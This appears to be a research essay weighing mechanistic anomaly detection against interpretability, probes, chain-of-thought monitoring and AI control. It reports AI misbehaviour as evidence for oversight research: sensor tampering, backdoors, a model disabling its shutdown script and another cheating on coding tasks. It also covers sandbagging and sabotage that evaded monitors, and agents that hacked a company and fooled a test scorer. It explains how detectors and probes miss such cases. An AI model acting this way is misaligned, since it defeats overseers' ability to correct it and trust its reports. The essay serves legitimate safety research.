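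Roger and colleagues also describe a network that would defeat the method. It computes whether each sensor will look good, whether because of a real diamond or a fake, and then checks that they all will. Trusted examples also use this final check, so no connection fades and the output still accepts fakes. This is a natural way to compute "all good", so the method works only if networks prefer a less obvious arrangement. Jenner grants that the method relies on assumptions about what networks learn most easily, but considers it more promising than hoping that ordinary training will produce an honest reporter.

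For each version of the diamond task, the researchers left a quarter of the harder types of action out of training. Their techniques did about as well on programs containing these new actions as on familiar ones. This is mildly encouraging, but people wrote the new actions in the same style as the old ones. The results also barely changed when the researchers replaced Python's keywords with random letters, which suggests that the models mostly relied on patterns in the generated programs rather than on understanding the code.

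The probe trained on disagreeing measurements is related to the deletion test, since it learns from failed tampering. About 15% of the untrusted diamond examples contained a disagreement. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that a capable AI that seldom fails would provide far fewer such examples. They suggest having people write examples of partial tampering, or having developers train a model to tamper in a safer environment. The probe's success on the text-properties task may have little to do with fragility, because a failed attempt there leaves no strong evidence of tampering.

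### Faulty readings and real changes

Statisticians face a similar problem when a sensor gives a strange reading, because either the sensor is faulty or what it measures has changed. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) distinguishes the two by checking whether things that depend on the measured quantity changed too, as they would if the change were real but not if only the record were wrong.

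They tried their method on records of New York taxi rides. One trip had a recorded distance of 9.4 miles, but it lasted 0.2 minutes, cost $2.50 and ended almost where it began. The other values all fit a very short ride, so the method classified the recorded distance as an error. Another trip of 1.8 miles cost $52, and its total and tip were consistent with that price. The method classified this as a real change in how the fare was set, which was correct because the ride used a flat airport rate.

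In the vault, a clever defence corresponds to a real change, since the diamond stays in place for a new reason and everything downstream follows from that. Tampering corresponds to a faulty reading. (Suhr and colleagues call a real change a "mechanistic anomaly", so their mechanistic anomalies include the harmless novelty that a MAD detector should accept.)

Their main theorem covers a broad family of models with polynomial relationships and bell-curve noise. If the causal graph and the normal behaviour are known, the data almost always determine how often each kind of fault occurs at each variable. The exception is a variable with nothing downstream, where even unlimited data determine only the combined rate. If the plate is the last variable in the chain, a strange weight could mean either a broken plate or a different object on it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any single fault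 will be classified correctly, since the two kinds can produce the same values.

The method makes several assumptions that are questionable for an AI system:

- **A causal graph of the right variables.** Developers know every connection in a neural network, but those connections link neurons, not concepts such as "the diamond is safe". On one physical test system, the graphs that software learned differed substantially from the true one, even when the data contained no anomalies.
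- **No hidden common causes.** If the variables don't include the diamond's real state, that state is a hidden common cause of the camera image and the plate reading. Finding it is the problem that ELK was meant to solve.
- **Readings that don't affect the system.** An agent that looks at the camera and then decides what to do breaks this assumption.
- **Rare, independent faults.** A planner that fakes the camera will fake the plate as well, so the faults come together.

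Independence is the most dangerous of these assumptions. Suppose a robber gets in, takes the diamond and fakes both sensors. The method compares the possibility of two faulty readings with that of one real change that somehow kept the diamond in place. If each fault and the real change all have a prior probability of one in 100, treating the faults as independent gives the pair a prior of one in 10,000. The method therefore initially favours the harmless explanation by 100 to 1, and better-coordinated tampering looks even more like a clever defence.

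Suhr and colleagues report that their method tolerated several violations of its assumptions, including some correlated faults, but they didn't design it to catch deliberate tampering. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) considers an attacker who falsifies some of a city's pedestrian counts. If the false counts are all consistent with one invented flow of people, a detector that looks only for statistical irregularities can't catch the attack.

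A MAD detector has an advantage over both of these methods because it can also examine the predictor, which has to account for the tampering no matter how consistent the faked readings are. But the predictor's activations can't be faulty in the way a sensor reading can, because each one is exactly what the network computed. Tampering appears there as one more computation that affects the output. The statistical method therefore does not carry over, although the principle of checking downstream effects may.

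### How much of the novelty objection remains

If the two-sensor test worked, it would answer the objection for new ways of reaching a familiar, measurable outcome. A new drill, a steel shutter or a nanobot battle would pass, as long as the model still computed the diamond's safety in a familiar way and the sensors depended on it as before. Roger and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a power plant. It might cheat by trading electricity instead of generating it, or by hacking the meters, but people can measure generation in many ways. The AI could then change how it runs the turbines without setting off an alarm. Roger and colleagues think such measurements would be enough to supervise quite powerful systems on many tasks.

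The detector could still mistake a harmless change in the sensors for tampering. If the owners replace the camera with a thermal one, the path from the diamond to the image is new. The detector could explain the new image separately and drop the image's link to the plate, as it does when there is tampering. Developers would need new trusted examples every time they changed how they measure an outcome, though that should happen less often than the AI changes its methods.

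Neither test helps much when the outcome itself is new, as with the first Dyson sphere, and neither helps when people can't measure the result soon after the action. Roger and colleagues give the example of research in which people would recognise a complete solution but can't judge the intermediate steps. An AI doing such research could quietly avoid doing good work without tampering with anything.

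Scheming poses a different problem. A model that openly seizes control doesn't need to make the sensors agree, so there may be no suspicious agreement to detect. Roger and colleagues suggest predicting the measurements before the AI acts. If the predictor is honest, a planned takeover will show up as either a bad predicted outcome or predicted tampering, and the overseer can block it. The same check could let the overseer approve a harmless emergency measure without waiting for an audit. But if the predictor is part of the scheming model, or cooperates with it, it may give false predictions just when a takeover begins. The overseer would then have to detect this dishonesty, and an unfamiliar emergency could still cause a false alarm.

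## Whether interpretability or AI control is a better use of effort

Developers could handle an alarm in the middle of an emergency more easily if they could read what had changed inside the model. They would respond differently to "it has found a new way to stop the robber" than to "it has stopped cooperating". MAD is designed to work without such labels so that developers don't have to understand the model. Some critics think developers will have to understand it anyway, and should therefore put their effort into interpretability. Others think developers can limit what a model does without knowing why it does it, and would put the effort into AI control.

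### What labels add

A reader raised the first criticism in a comment to Jenner. Suppose a computer searches for the circuit behind a model's answer that the diamond is safe, but the model is a human simulator. On trusted inputs, the circuit runs from the footage through a model of human judgement to "safe". When a thief fakes the footage, the same circuit still answers "safe". Nothing outside the circuit contributes to the answer, so the mismatch that Jenner's partial-circuit argument relies on never appears. If the circuit had labels, researchers would see that it represents a viewer's beliefs rather than the state of the diamond.

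Xu suggested testing such a component together with the predictor, which would partly address this because the faked footage has an unusual cause that a detector could find further upstream. Jenner agreed that the reader had found an important difficulty and said he had glossed over it. For cases that people can't judge even with great effort, he thinks the method needs another ingredient, which could be interpretability, ARC's two-sensor test or something like exclusion fine-tuning.

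Jenner is far from confident that the alternatives to interpretability will work, but he considers it just as speculative to expect interpretability to solve measurement tampering in the foreseeable future. He also thinks the two approaches' chances of success are at least not perfectly correlated. If he is right, pursuing both gives a better chance that at least one succeeds than pursuing either alone.

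Each could also make the other easier. Jenner and colleagues point out that many detectors can identify what made an input anomalous, such as an unusually large activation in one direction. Interpretability researchers could then study that direction instead of the whole network, and might determine whether the anomaly is harmful. This would save a lot of labelling, but only for anomalies that the detector flags.

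### Benchmarks and neglected work

Jenner and colleagues argue that progress on MAD is much easier to measure than progress on interpretability. Researchers who plant a backdoor know which inputs trigger it, so they can count how many of those inputs a detector catches. There is no comparable way to check whether a researcher has understood a network. MAD researchers can also borrow datasets and methods from work on backdoors and adversarial images, and researchers in those fields might take up MAD for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

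MAD tests can also be used to evaluate interpretability tools. Jenner and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders find a network's natural units, simple anomaly detectors should work better on those units than on raw activations. Johnston and colleagues later made a similar comparison on the quirky models and found that the autoencoder features made little difference. This result is clear but narrow, and the tests don't measure understanding, which is what many interpretability researchers want most.

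The answer key is also less certain than it looks, because people have to agree on what counts as anomalous. One commenter proposed a test using prompts that contain text optimised to make a model give a fixed answer, such as 170, to any sum. If the sum is 78 + 92, the model gives the right answer with or without the optimised text, but presumably for different reasons. Another commenter replied that it is hard to know how much the text contributed in this case, since the model may also have added the numbers. If the forced answer is wrong, the label is more certain, but the anomaly may be much easier to detect. The most reliable test cases may therefore be the least like the tampering that MAD is meant to catch.

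Jenner and colleagues accept that every benchmark with known answers might be a bad stand-in for real cases, and that researchers may end up optimising for a benchmark's flaws. They suggest using many benchmarks that isolate different difficulties and making some of them artificially hard.

They also argue that MAD is neglected. When they wrote, they knew of very few people running experiments on it. ARC worked mainly on theory, EleutherAI had run an experiment as part of a broader project, and their own group often worked on MAD only part-time. By contrast, the podcaster Robert Wiblin says interpretability has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

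A small field often has easy improvements left, and the success of the perturbed-weights detector fits that pattern. But a problem isn't necessarily solvable just because few people work on it, and even ARC now mostly treats mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) as a low priority.

### Where interpretability stands

Leading interpretability researchers have also lowered their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explains why it moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks. The team says near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, though it can't rule out success with more time and investment. According to Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda argues for research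 on measurable tasks that connect to concrete safety goals.

The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable sparse autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. The autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal. MAD is also meant to find the unexpected, but it has to do so automatically, on every output.

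Researchers have already solved at least one practical problem by understanding only one thing about a model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% on the company's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers identified a direction in the model's activations associated with being evaluated. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

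The same case also points to a problem for MAD. If developers had used those tests as trusted examples, the model would have behaved well on them partly because it recognised that it was being tested. In deployment, this reason would often be absent even when the model was doing nothing wrong. A detector that flagged its absence would constantly raise false alarms, while one that ignored it would miss a change that affects whether the model behaves well.

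Anthropic has since developed a way to produce many labels at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a model's internal state into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, either now or later. To build it, researchers calculate how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They then average these effects over a thousand prompts:

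*J* = E[∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(layer, *t*)]

*h* stands for the activations, *t* is a position in the text, and *t′* is the same position or any later one. Multiplying an activation by *J* estimates its typical effect on the final layer, and the model's own output step converts the result into a score for each word. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example in which a model is prompted for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern changes the answer from 8 to 6, so the answer depends on the pattern the lens found.

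Researchers also applied the lens to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, they made each response begin with "I" and read the lens at that word. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" ranked highly, while a normal version of the model showed essentially none of them.

MAD might perform worse than the lens on this model. The warning signs appear even on ordinary requests, so a trusted set made from the model's unremarkable outputs would include them, and the detector would learn to treat them as normal. It could then flag cheating only if something else changed when the model cheated. The lens shows labels such as "secretly", which are worrying even if they have always been there. This advantage matters most when a model is already scheming while developers collect their trusted examples.

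However, the researchers knew how they had trained the model and counted words from a fixed list related to deception. In a new situation, they might not know which words to look for. They can't make sense of some readouts, and the basic lens covers only concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate. For example, "robber", "camera" and "fake" would fit a plan to stop tampering as well as a plan to help with it.

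The lens also covers only part of the model. Anthropic says that the patterns it detects account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and that the model can still write fluently and recall facts without them. Multi-step reasoning does depend on these patterns, so the lens may help catch elaborate plans. But the researchers can't predict whether a given task will use them, so the absence of a warning word is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

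### Known harms and unknown ones

Developers who know what harm they are looking for can train a probe on labelled examples of it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use activations that Gemini 2.5 Flash computes anyway, so they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check each request. Using a probe and sending the 8% of cases it was least certain about to a language model gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini, whereas the MAD detectors described earlier have only been tested in the laboratory.

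Probes also do worse on inputs unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues trained one type of probe only on short prompts, and it missed about 10% of short attacks. When they placed attacks in very long prompts full of computer code, it missed 88%. Training on long prompts reduced this to 1.3% but was 22 times as expensive. A better design missed 3% without being trained on long prompts. Another caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The probe they selected for further tests still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

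A change in format alone can make a probe miss a harm it has learned to recognise. Developers can fix this once they identify which change caused it, but in open-ended deployment they may not identify it in time.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out another limitation, that each linear probe measures one concept chosen by a researcher. Xu described to Filan an extreme case of a harm for which nobody has real examples, in which an AI kills everyone after hacking every heartbeat monitor and camera to keep showing healthy people. Xu hoped that MAD could catch this, but he wasn't sure it would be easier than checking specifically for deception or hacked sensors.

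Developers can partly make up for the lack of examples by inventing some, as they do when they train probes on staged coups. This leaves out harms that nobody has thought of and harms that don't resemble the staged examples closely enough. The failures on long prompts suggest that the second group could be large. A method that needs no examples of harm is a natural way to cover both groups, but researchers have not yet shown that MAD detectors catch harms that probes miss.

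Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that developers will often have extra information in real cases, such as failed tampering or a few bad examples, and would certainly want to use it. They find it plausible that specialised methods would be better overall, but see generic MAD as a good starting point and a baseline for judging specialised methods.

### Models whose reasoning is harder to read

The easiest label to obtain is one that the model writes itself. Many AI systems reason in words before they act, and developers can read this chain of thought.

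*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case where reading a model's chain of thought was enough to find a likely explanation for its behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Researchers concluded from its reasoning that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear that shutdown came first, it always complied. A detector might have flagged the sabotage as unusual, but the written reasoning suggested a harmless explanation that the researchers could test.

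Evidence from a model's chain of thought is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes the model's safety documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

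OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and says that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Astra may misbehave less, but if the flags depended partly on its chain of thought, some of the drop could come from its reasoning being harder to read.

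Changes in how companies build models could make their reasoning harder to read. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more reasoning between written words. Safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until none of a model's reasoning was readable.

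OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. This strengthens the case for methods that use a model's internals, but it supports probes and the J-lens as much as MAD.

### Limiting what a system can do

AI control avoids most of these questions because it doesn't require a definition of "mechanism" or a clean set of trusted examples. If the vault's AI has no access to the cameras, it can't loop their feeds, whatever its reasons. If an agent can't reach the internet, it can't send stolen files there, and a spending limit caps the money it can lose. Developers can also check an action's effects, such as whether a command would delete the only backup. OpenAI used general measures of this kind for Astra, including stricter isolation and monitoring of the model's full activity, although it regards alignment as the main protection.

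These measures instead assume that developers can enforce the limits, anticipate the ways around them, and judge the actions they check. The last assumption fails for the hardest kind of tampering, where nobody can tell a good plan from a bad one.

Open-ended deployment makes it harder to keep fixed limits on what an AI can access. Suppose a robber starts attacking the cameras and the AI needs access to repair them. If developers refuse, they lose a useful defence, much as they would after a false alarm. If they agree, the AI can tamper with the cameras. Developers face a similar choice with every new tool or permission, and nobody can settle all of these choices in advance.

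Still, control and theory together might make experiments on MAD unnecessary. On this view, control is enough while people can judge most of what AI systems do, and a worst-case theory like ARC's will be needed once they can't. Today's detectors are too unreliable to replace control, and they offer no guarantee that could replace such a theory.

Jenner and colleagues answer that they favour pursuing all of these approaches in parallel, and that MAD is a good use of additional effort because so few people work on it. This doesn't really address the claim that the other two approaches cover everything. They address it better elsewhere in their post, where they argue that if the theory ever produces a practical algorithm, researchers will need benchmarks and simple detectors to compare it with.

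The proposed division of labour also depends on theory being ready when control stops being enough. Christiano's low odds for ARC's most ambitious goals make that unwise to count on. If theory is late, developers will have to use whatever practical methods exist by then to oversee systems they can't understand. That justifies some work on detectors now, but it is an equally good reason to improve probes and interpretability.

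### How the approaches compare

| Approach | What it must assume | What it gives if it half works | How novelty hurts it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAD | Acceptable reasons on the trusted set, and a measurable difference when they change | Warnings about some unforeseen harms, with many false alarms | Harmless new methods set off alarms |
| Interpretability | Researchers can find and correctly label the parts that matter | Better tests and audits, and explanations of some alarms | New concepts may have no label |
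| Supervised probes | Labelled or staged examples that resemble the real harm | Cheap detection of many known harms | Familiar harms in a new form get through |
| Reading the chain of thought | The text reflects the reasoning behind the action | Quick explanations of much ordinary behaviour | New designs may move reasoning out of the text |
| AI control | Enforceable limits, and actions that people or trusted systems can judge | Less damage from some failures | New permissions create new routes to harm |

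Interpretability and control look better than MAD if each only partly works. Subtracting one direction from Sonnet 4.5's activations was useful even though most of the model was still not understood, and a spending limit is useful even if other limits fail. A MAD detector that only partly works takes up reviewers' time with every false alarm, and a day without alarms doesn't show that nothing anomalous happened.

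Developers can use several methods together, so the value of MAD depends on whether it catches cases the others miss. In a made-up example, a probe misses 40% of attacks and a MAD detector misses 50%. Together they miss 20% if their misses are independent, but still 40% if the detector catches only attacks that the probe already catches. In both cases, the detector adds false alarms. If each method flags a different 1% of harmless cases, reviewers have twice as many false alarms to investigate as with the probe alone.

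In Raghav's experiments, adding a second check that used the same input didn't help. Probes and most MAD detectors both rely on activations, so they may miss many of the same attacks. The perturbed-weights detector measures something else and might overlap less with a probe, but it takes much more compute to run.

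## Experiments that could settle the dispute

Nobody has measured how much these methods overlap, so nobody knows what MAD would add to a good set of probes. Evidence on mechanism boundaries, novelty and model size is just as scarce, but researchers could run experiments on all of these questions now. ARC and Jenner's group have proposed several designs. Designs marked below as new suggestions have no published source.

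### One output, two possible causes

ARC proposed testing detectors on what it calls natural mechanism distinctions, which need no planted behaviour. Researchers pick something that an ordinary language model does for two different reasons. They use many examples where the first reason applies as the trusted set, then check whether a detector flags new examples where the second applies.

In one of ARC's examples, a character in a story answers a factual question wrongly, either because the model hasn't learned the answer or because it has but represents the character as someone who doesn't know it or would lie. In another, a character screams because the model represents the character as either scared or excited.

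To label the wrong answers, researchers could ask the model the same question outside the story, in several wordings. If it always answers correctly there, its mistake in the story probably comes from the character. This test can fail because a prompt may change what a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini, after being told that it was Qwen, a different model, was very hard to convince otherwise. The paper concludes that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself rather than making it lie.

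The detector could also get a perfect score just by recognising easy questions, because every trusted mistake involves a question that the model finds hard and every anomalous one a question that it finds easy. A new suggestion is to add trusted examples in which characters, including some who know very little, answer easy questions correctly. Easy questions, ignorant characters and wrong answers would then all be familiar, and only a wrong answer to an easy question would be new.

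The test should also include differences that don't matter, which is another new suggestion. Suppose the trusted mistakes are all about history and the new ones are about chemistry, but the model makes both because it doesn't know the answer. A detector that flags the chemistry mistakes separates the reasons for mistakes too finely, and one that misses the ignorant character groups them too broadly.

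Researchers could write 50 distinctions of each kind, set the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless cases, and measure how many of the real differences the detector catches. If one detector did well on nearly all of them without retuning, networks would seem to have clear enough boundaries for MAD, even without a definition of "mechanism". If the detector could never catch the ignorant character without also flagging chemistry, the sceptics would have the better case.

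A failure counts against mechanistic anomaly detection only if the model contains the information that the detector needs. Jenner and colleagues want hard tasks that there are strong reasons to think are solvable, so that failure would be strong evidence against the method. One check is to train a classifier on labelled examples of both normal and anomalous causes. If the classifier can tell them apart and the detector can't, the detector has missed information that was available. If neither can, the result is inconclusive.

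One of ARC's toy examples doesn't require guessing at a model's beliefs. A program turns a string of 10,000 bits into a picture of lines, circles and squares, and a network reports whether there is a square near the centre. When there is one, the program usually drew it as a square, but occasionally four separate lines happen to form it. The bits record which of these happened. As with Xu's diamond classifier, the detector has to examine the program and the network together.

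### Letting attackers study the detector first

ARC also suggested a backdoor contest in which the defender commits to a detection method before the attacker decides how to plant the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues define a formal game that likewise assumes the attacker knows the defender's strategy.

In a practical version, defenders would publish their code and their rule for setting the threshold. Attackers would then train a model that does its normal work as well as before but misbehaves on a randomly chosen trigger. The defenders would receive the model and judge inputs one at a time. The score should be the detection rate, at a 1% false-positive rate, against the most successful attack, since an average over many weak attacks could hide one that always works.

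The perturbed-weights detector hasn't been tested this way. Keenan and colleagues tried it on a model trained to hide its backdoor, but that training penalised differences in activations, which their detector doesn't use. An attacker who had read their paper could instead train the backdoor so that its loss rises and falls with the losses on trusted examples.

ARC says that becoming confident the defender can reliably win would be meaningful evidence about whether people can distinguish mechanisms within a model. A defeat would be harder to interpret, because an attacker with complete freedom could use cryptographic tricks that ordinary training is unlikely to produce. A new suggestion is to run two contests, one in which attackers may edit the weights freely and one in which they may only choose training examples. A defender's loss in the second contest would be stronger evidence against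 MAD than a loss in the first.

As a related test, Jenner and colleagues propose training a model to avoid the detector's alarms. Researchers would need a setting where they know whether tampering took place, such as the vault programs that Roger and colleagues built. If the alarms and the tampering both stopped, developers could use the detector to improve their models. If the alarms stopped but the tampering continued, even ARC's proposal to choose actions that don't raise an alarm would look risky, because it also selects for plans that the detector misses.

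### Making honest plans as strange as tampering

A detector that responds only to novelty can do well on a benchmark if the harmless cases are all familiar. A fair test of the novelty objection needs honest plans and tampering that are equally far from the trusted set.

ARC's toy vault is a good setting for such an experiment. It is a grid with walls, rocks of various colours and weights, a diamond on a pressure plate, and two cameras that record the colour of whatever is in front of them. A robot has 200 steps to move objects before a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. Researchers train a model to predict the sensor readings from the starting layout and the robot's actions. The robot can push rocks to unusual places either to trap the robber or to fake the sensor readings, by blocking each camera with a diamond-coloured rock and getting a rock of the right weight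 onto the plate.

ARC doesn't say how to measure distance from the trusted set. A new suggestion is to add rules that no trusted example used, such as ice that rocks slide across or mirrors that redirect a camera's view, and count how many of them a plan relies on. Each honest plan would have a matching tampering plan of the same length that relies on the same number of new rules. A separate team should write the rules after the defenders have frozen their detector. The simulator tracks the diamond, so the labels are certain.

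At each distance, researchers would set the threshold to flag 1% of honest plans and record how much tampering the detector catches. The table shows invented results for two detectors.

| New rules used by the plan | Tampering caught by detector A | Tampering caught by detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 94% | 78% |
| 2 | 92% | 41% |
| 4 | 91% | 9% |
| 8 | 90% | 1% |

Detector A still separates tampering from honest plans when both are very unfamiliar, which would support the claim that mechanistic anomaly detection can scale. With eight new rules, detector B flags tampering no more often than it flags honest plans, as the sceptics predict.

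This curve favors the detector, because researchers reset the threshold at every distance using honest plans that real developers might not have. Researchers should also draw a second curve that keeps the threshold chosen on the trusted set and shows the share of honest plans flagged. Even detector A might flag 60% of honest plans at a distance of eight, although its scores would still separate them from plans that involve tampering.

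ARC expects these toy worlds to be fairly easy for other methods, since simply training a classifier to tell the two cases apart should work. A detector's failure there would therefore count strongly against it, while success would be less conclusive because a grid has a short list of rules, unlike real deployment.

Another new experiment would run a detector silently alongside a real assistant for several months, with a frozen threshold, while the company adds tools. If misbehaviour is rare, nearly every alarm is false, so the alarm rate is a good estimate of the false-positive rate without any labelling. If the alarm rate jumped with each new tool, that would bear out Matolcsi's fear about drilling machines, while a nearly steady rate would largely dispel it. A detector that never raises an alarm would also pass, so the researchers would have to include some staged tampering to check that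 the detector catches it.

### Larger models and unplanted misbehaviour

Keenan and colleagues list performance at different model sizes as a question for future work. So far, researchers have mostly compared pairs of models from different families, such as Gemma 2B and Llama 8B, so size isn't the only thing that differs. A better test would apply one detector to five or more models of different sizes from a single family, with the same tasks and trusted examples. If detection held steady or improved as size increased, that would support the case for scaling, while a consistent decline would support the sceptics.

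The models would also need to have learned the anomalous behaviour equally well. When Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on 1,024 examples, it responded correctly to 74% of triggered prompts, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.78. After 4,096 examples, those figures were 98% and 0.94. If larger models learn a backdoor faster, they could appear easier to monitor for that reason alone.

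Planted behaviour also differs from scheming in that a backdoored model has practised misbehaving during training, whereas a schemer would do it for the first time in deployment. Jenner and colleagues note that retraining on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors but makes no sense against a schemer, because its trusted data is just its normal training data. They suggest that adversarial inputs or broken spurious correlations might be closer substitutes for scheming. For example, a classifier whose training images show boats only on water may learn to rely on the water and then label a floating crate as a boat, although nobody trained it to make that mistake.

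### The agent logs of July 2026

Misbehaviour by real agents would be better evidence. During a test of their cybersecurity skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and around 700 joined the attack, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. Many of the agents thought their tasks were impossible and had set out to cheat the test's automated scorer.

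Those attempts to cheat matter more for MAD than the break-in does, because a fooled scorer records a success. Researchers with access to the model could run the recorded text through it again to recover its activations, then check whether a detector would have flagged the agents when they started cheating. The roughly 500 agents that used the board without joining the attack might serve as a comparison group, since they also encountered something new, but researchers would have to check whether some of them were cheating the scorer too. Both the rerun and the comparison group are new suggestions.

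A clean trusted set would be hard to find because, as Shivam reports, agents had been leaving notes for one another during training runs since May. The labels are also uncertain because METR used AI models to help analyse the logs, and its chief scientist said the agents' reasoning often swayed those models, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to one week of activity. This experiment would need outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants them to have that access.

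Even with good labels, 700 attackers wouldn't amount to 700 separate tests, because the agents shared tools and gave one another assignments. In a sample of 30, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. A detector that missed the whole episode would look bad, but catching it would be closer to passing one test than 700.

The Decoder says that an earlier METR report documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If those incidents were independent and a detector caught all 44, its miss rate could be as high as 7%. The logs would make a valuable case study, but we can't use them to settle how often a detector misses misbehaviour.

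### Equal budgets for rival methods

We suggest a new experiment to test whether MAD is worth the effort. Three teams would get the same model and the same budget of staff time, computing and labelled data. One team would build a MAD detector, another supervised probes, and the third a monitor based on interpretability tools. A fourth group would then create kinds of misbehaviour that none of the teams had been told to expect.

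Results from Tehabsim and colleagues show why the misbehaviour has to be new to everyone. They changed 200 of the malicious examples that the detector MTK uses for comparison so that they resembled one type of jailbreak. On Llama 3, detection of that type rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven types fell from about 79% to 73%. A team that knew which misbehaviour would be tested could therefore get an excellent score without being any better at detecting kinds it hadn't anticipated.

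On the model Mistral, the detection rate for the same type of jailbreak ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which comparison examples the researchers randomly drew. Each team should therefore rebuild its monitor several times with different random draws and report all the results.

The most useful experiment would compare probes alone with a combination of probes and mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), allowing each setup the same total number of false alarms. If the combination catches more of the unexpected misbehaviour, MAD is worth including, but if it catches less, developers would do better to improve their probes. The comparison should also account for the cost of running each monitor.

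### How many cases a verdict needs

If a detector's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so *n* trials without an error give a 95% upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n* (the 3/*n* rule). A single error raises that bound to about 4.7/*n*.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
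| --- | --- | --- |
| False-positive rate below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| False-positive rate below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| Miss rate below 10% | 30 | 47 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 300 | 470 |

The harmless cases have to be new, because 300,000 familiar requests wouldn't measure false alarms on unfamiliar work. Researchers also have to set the number of cases in advance. If they keep adding cases until the result looks good, the bounds no longer hold.

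Certifying the cases is a bigger obstacle than computing time. At 26 seconds each, the perturbed-weights detector could check 300,000 outputs from Llama 8B in about 2,200 hours on one processor. If people spent an hour certifying each case, the work would take about 150 years of full-time labour. Only simulated worlds, or silent trials in which almost every alarm is false, can supply that many cases with much less labour.

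Collecting independent cases is harder than collecting many cases. If 300,000 cases are really 3,000 tasks with 100 variants each, and all the variants of a task pass or fail together, the bound is one in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000. Tehabsim and colleagues found this kind of repetition in existing data, where 500 jailbreak prompts all made the same underlying request, and built a replacement with 850 different requests. The same applies to anomalies. Testing on 300 ways of looping a camera feed gives little evidence about catching a robber who swaps the diamond.

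### What no benchmark can show

Jenner and colleagues fear that benchmarks with known answers are a poor stand-in for real cases. This may be hard to test, especially for scheming, because developers can build a MAD detector without examples of betrayal but need real examples to measure how many it misses.

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have clear examples of strategic deception, in which a model acts to give someone a false belief. A backdoored model that responds to a trigger may only be following a learned reflex, and a model in a staged scenario may be playing a part. When the researchers asked several Google models about prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, the larger and newer ones mostly answered that real users were unlikely to write them. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that the author was an AI safety researcher. A detector could do well on such cases by recognising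 fiction rather than deception.

Labels taken from a model's chain of thought have a different flaw, which is that they record deception only when the model mentions it there. A detector that caught an unmentioned lie would be marked as raising a false alarm. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors developed on simple cases succeed on serious ones, but they don't claim that these detectors will fail.

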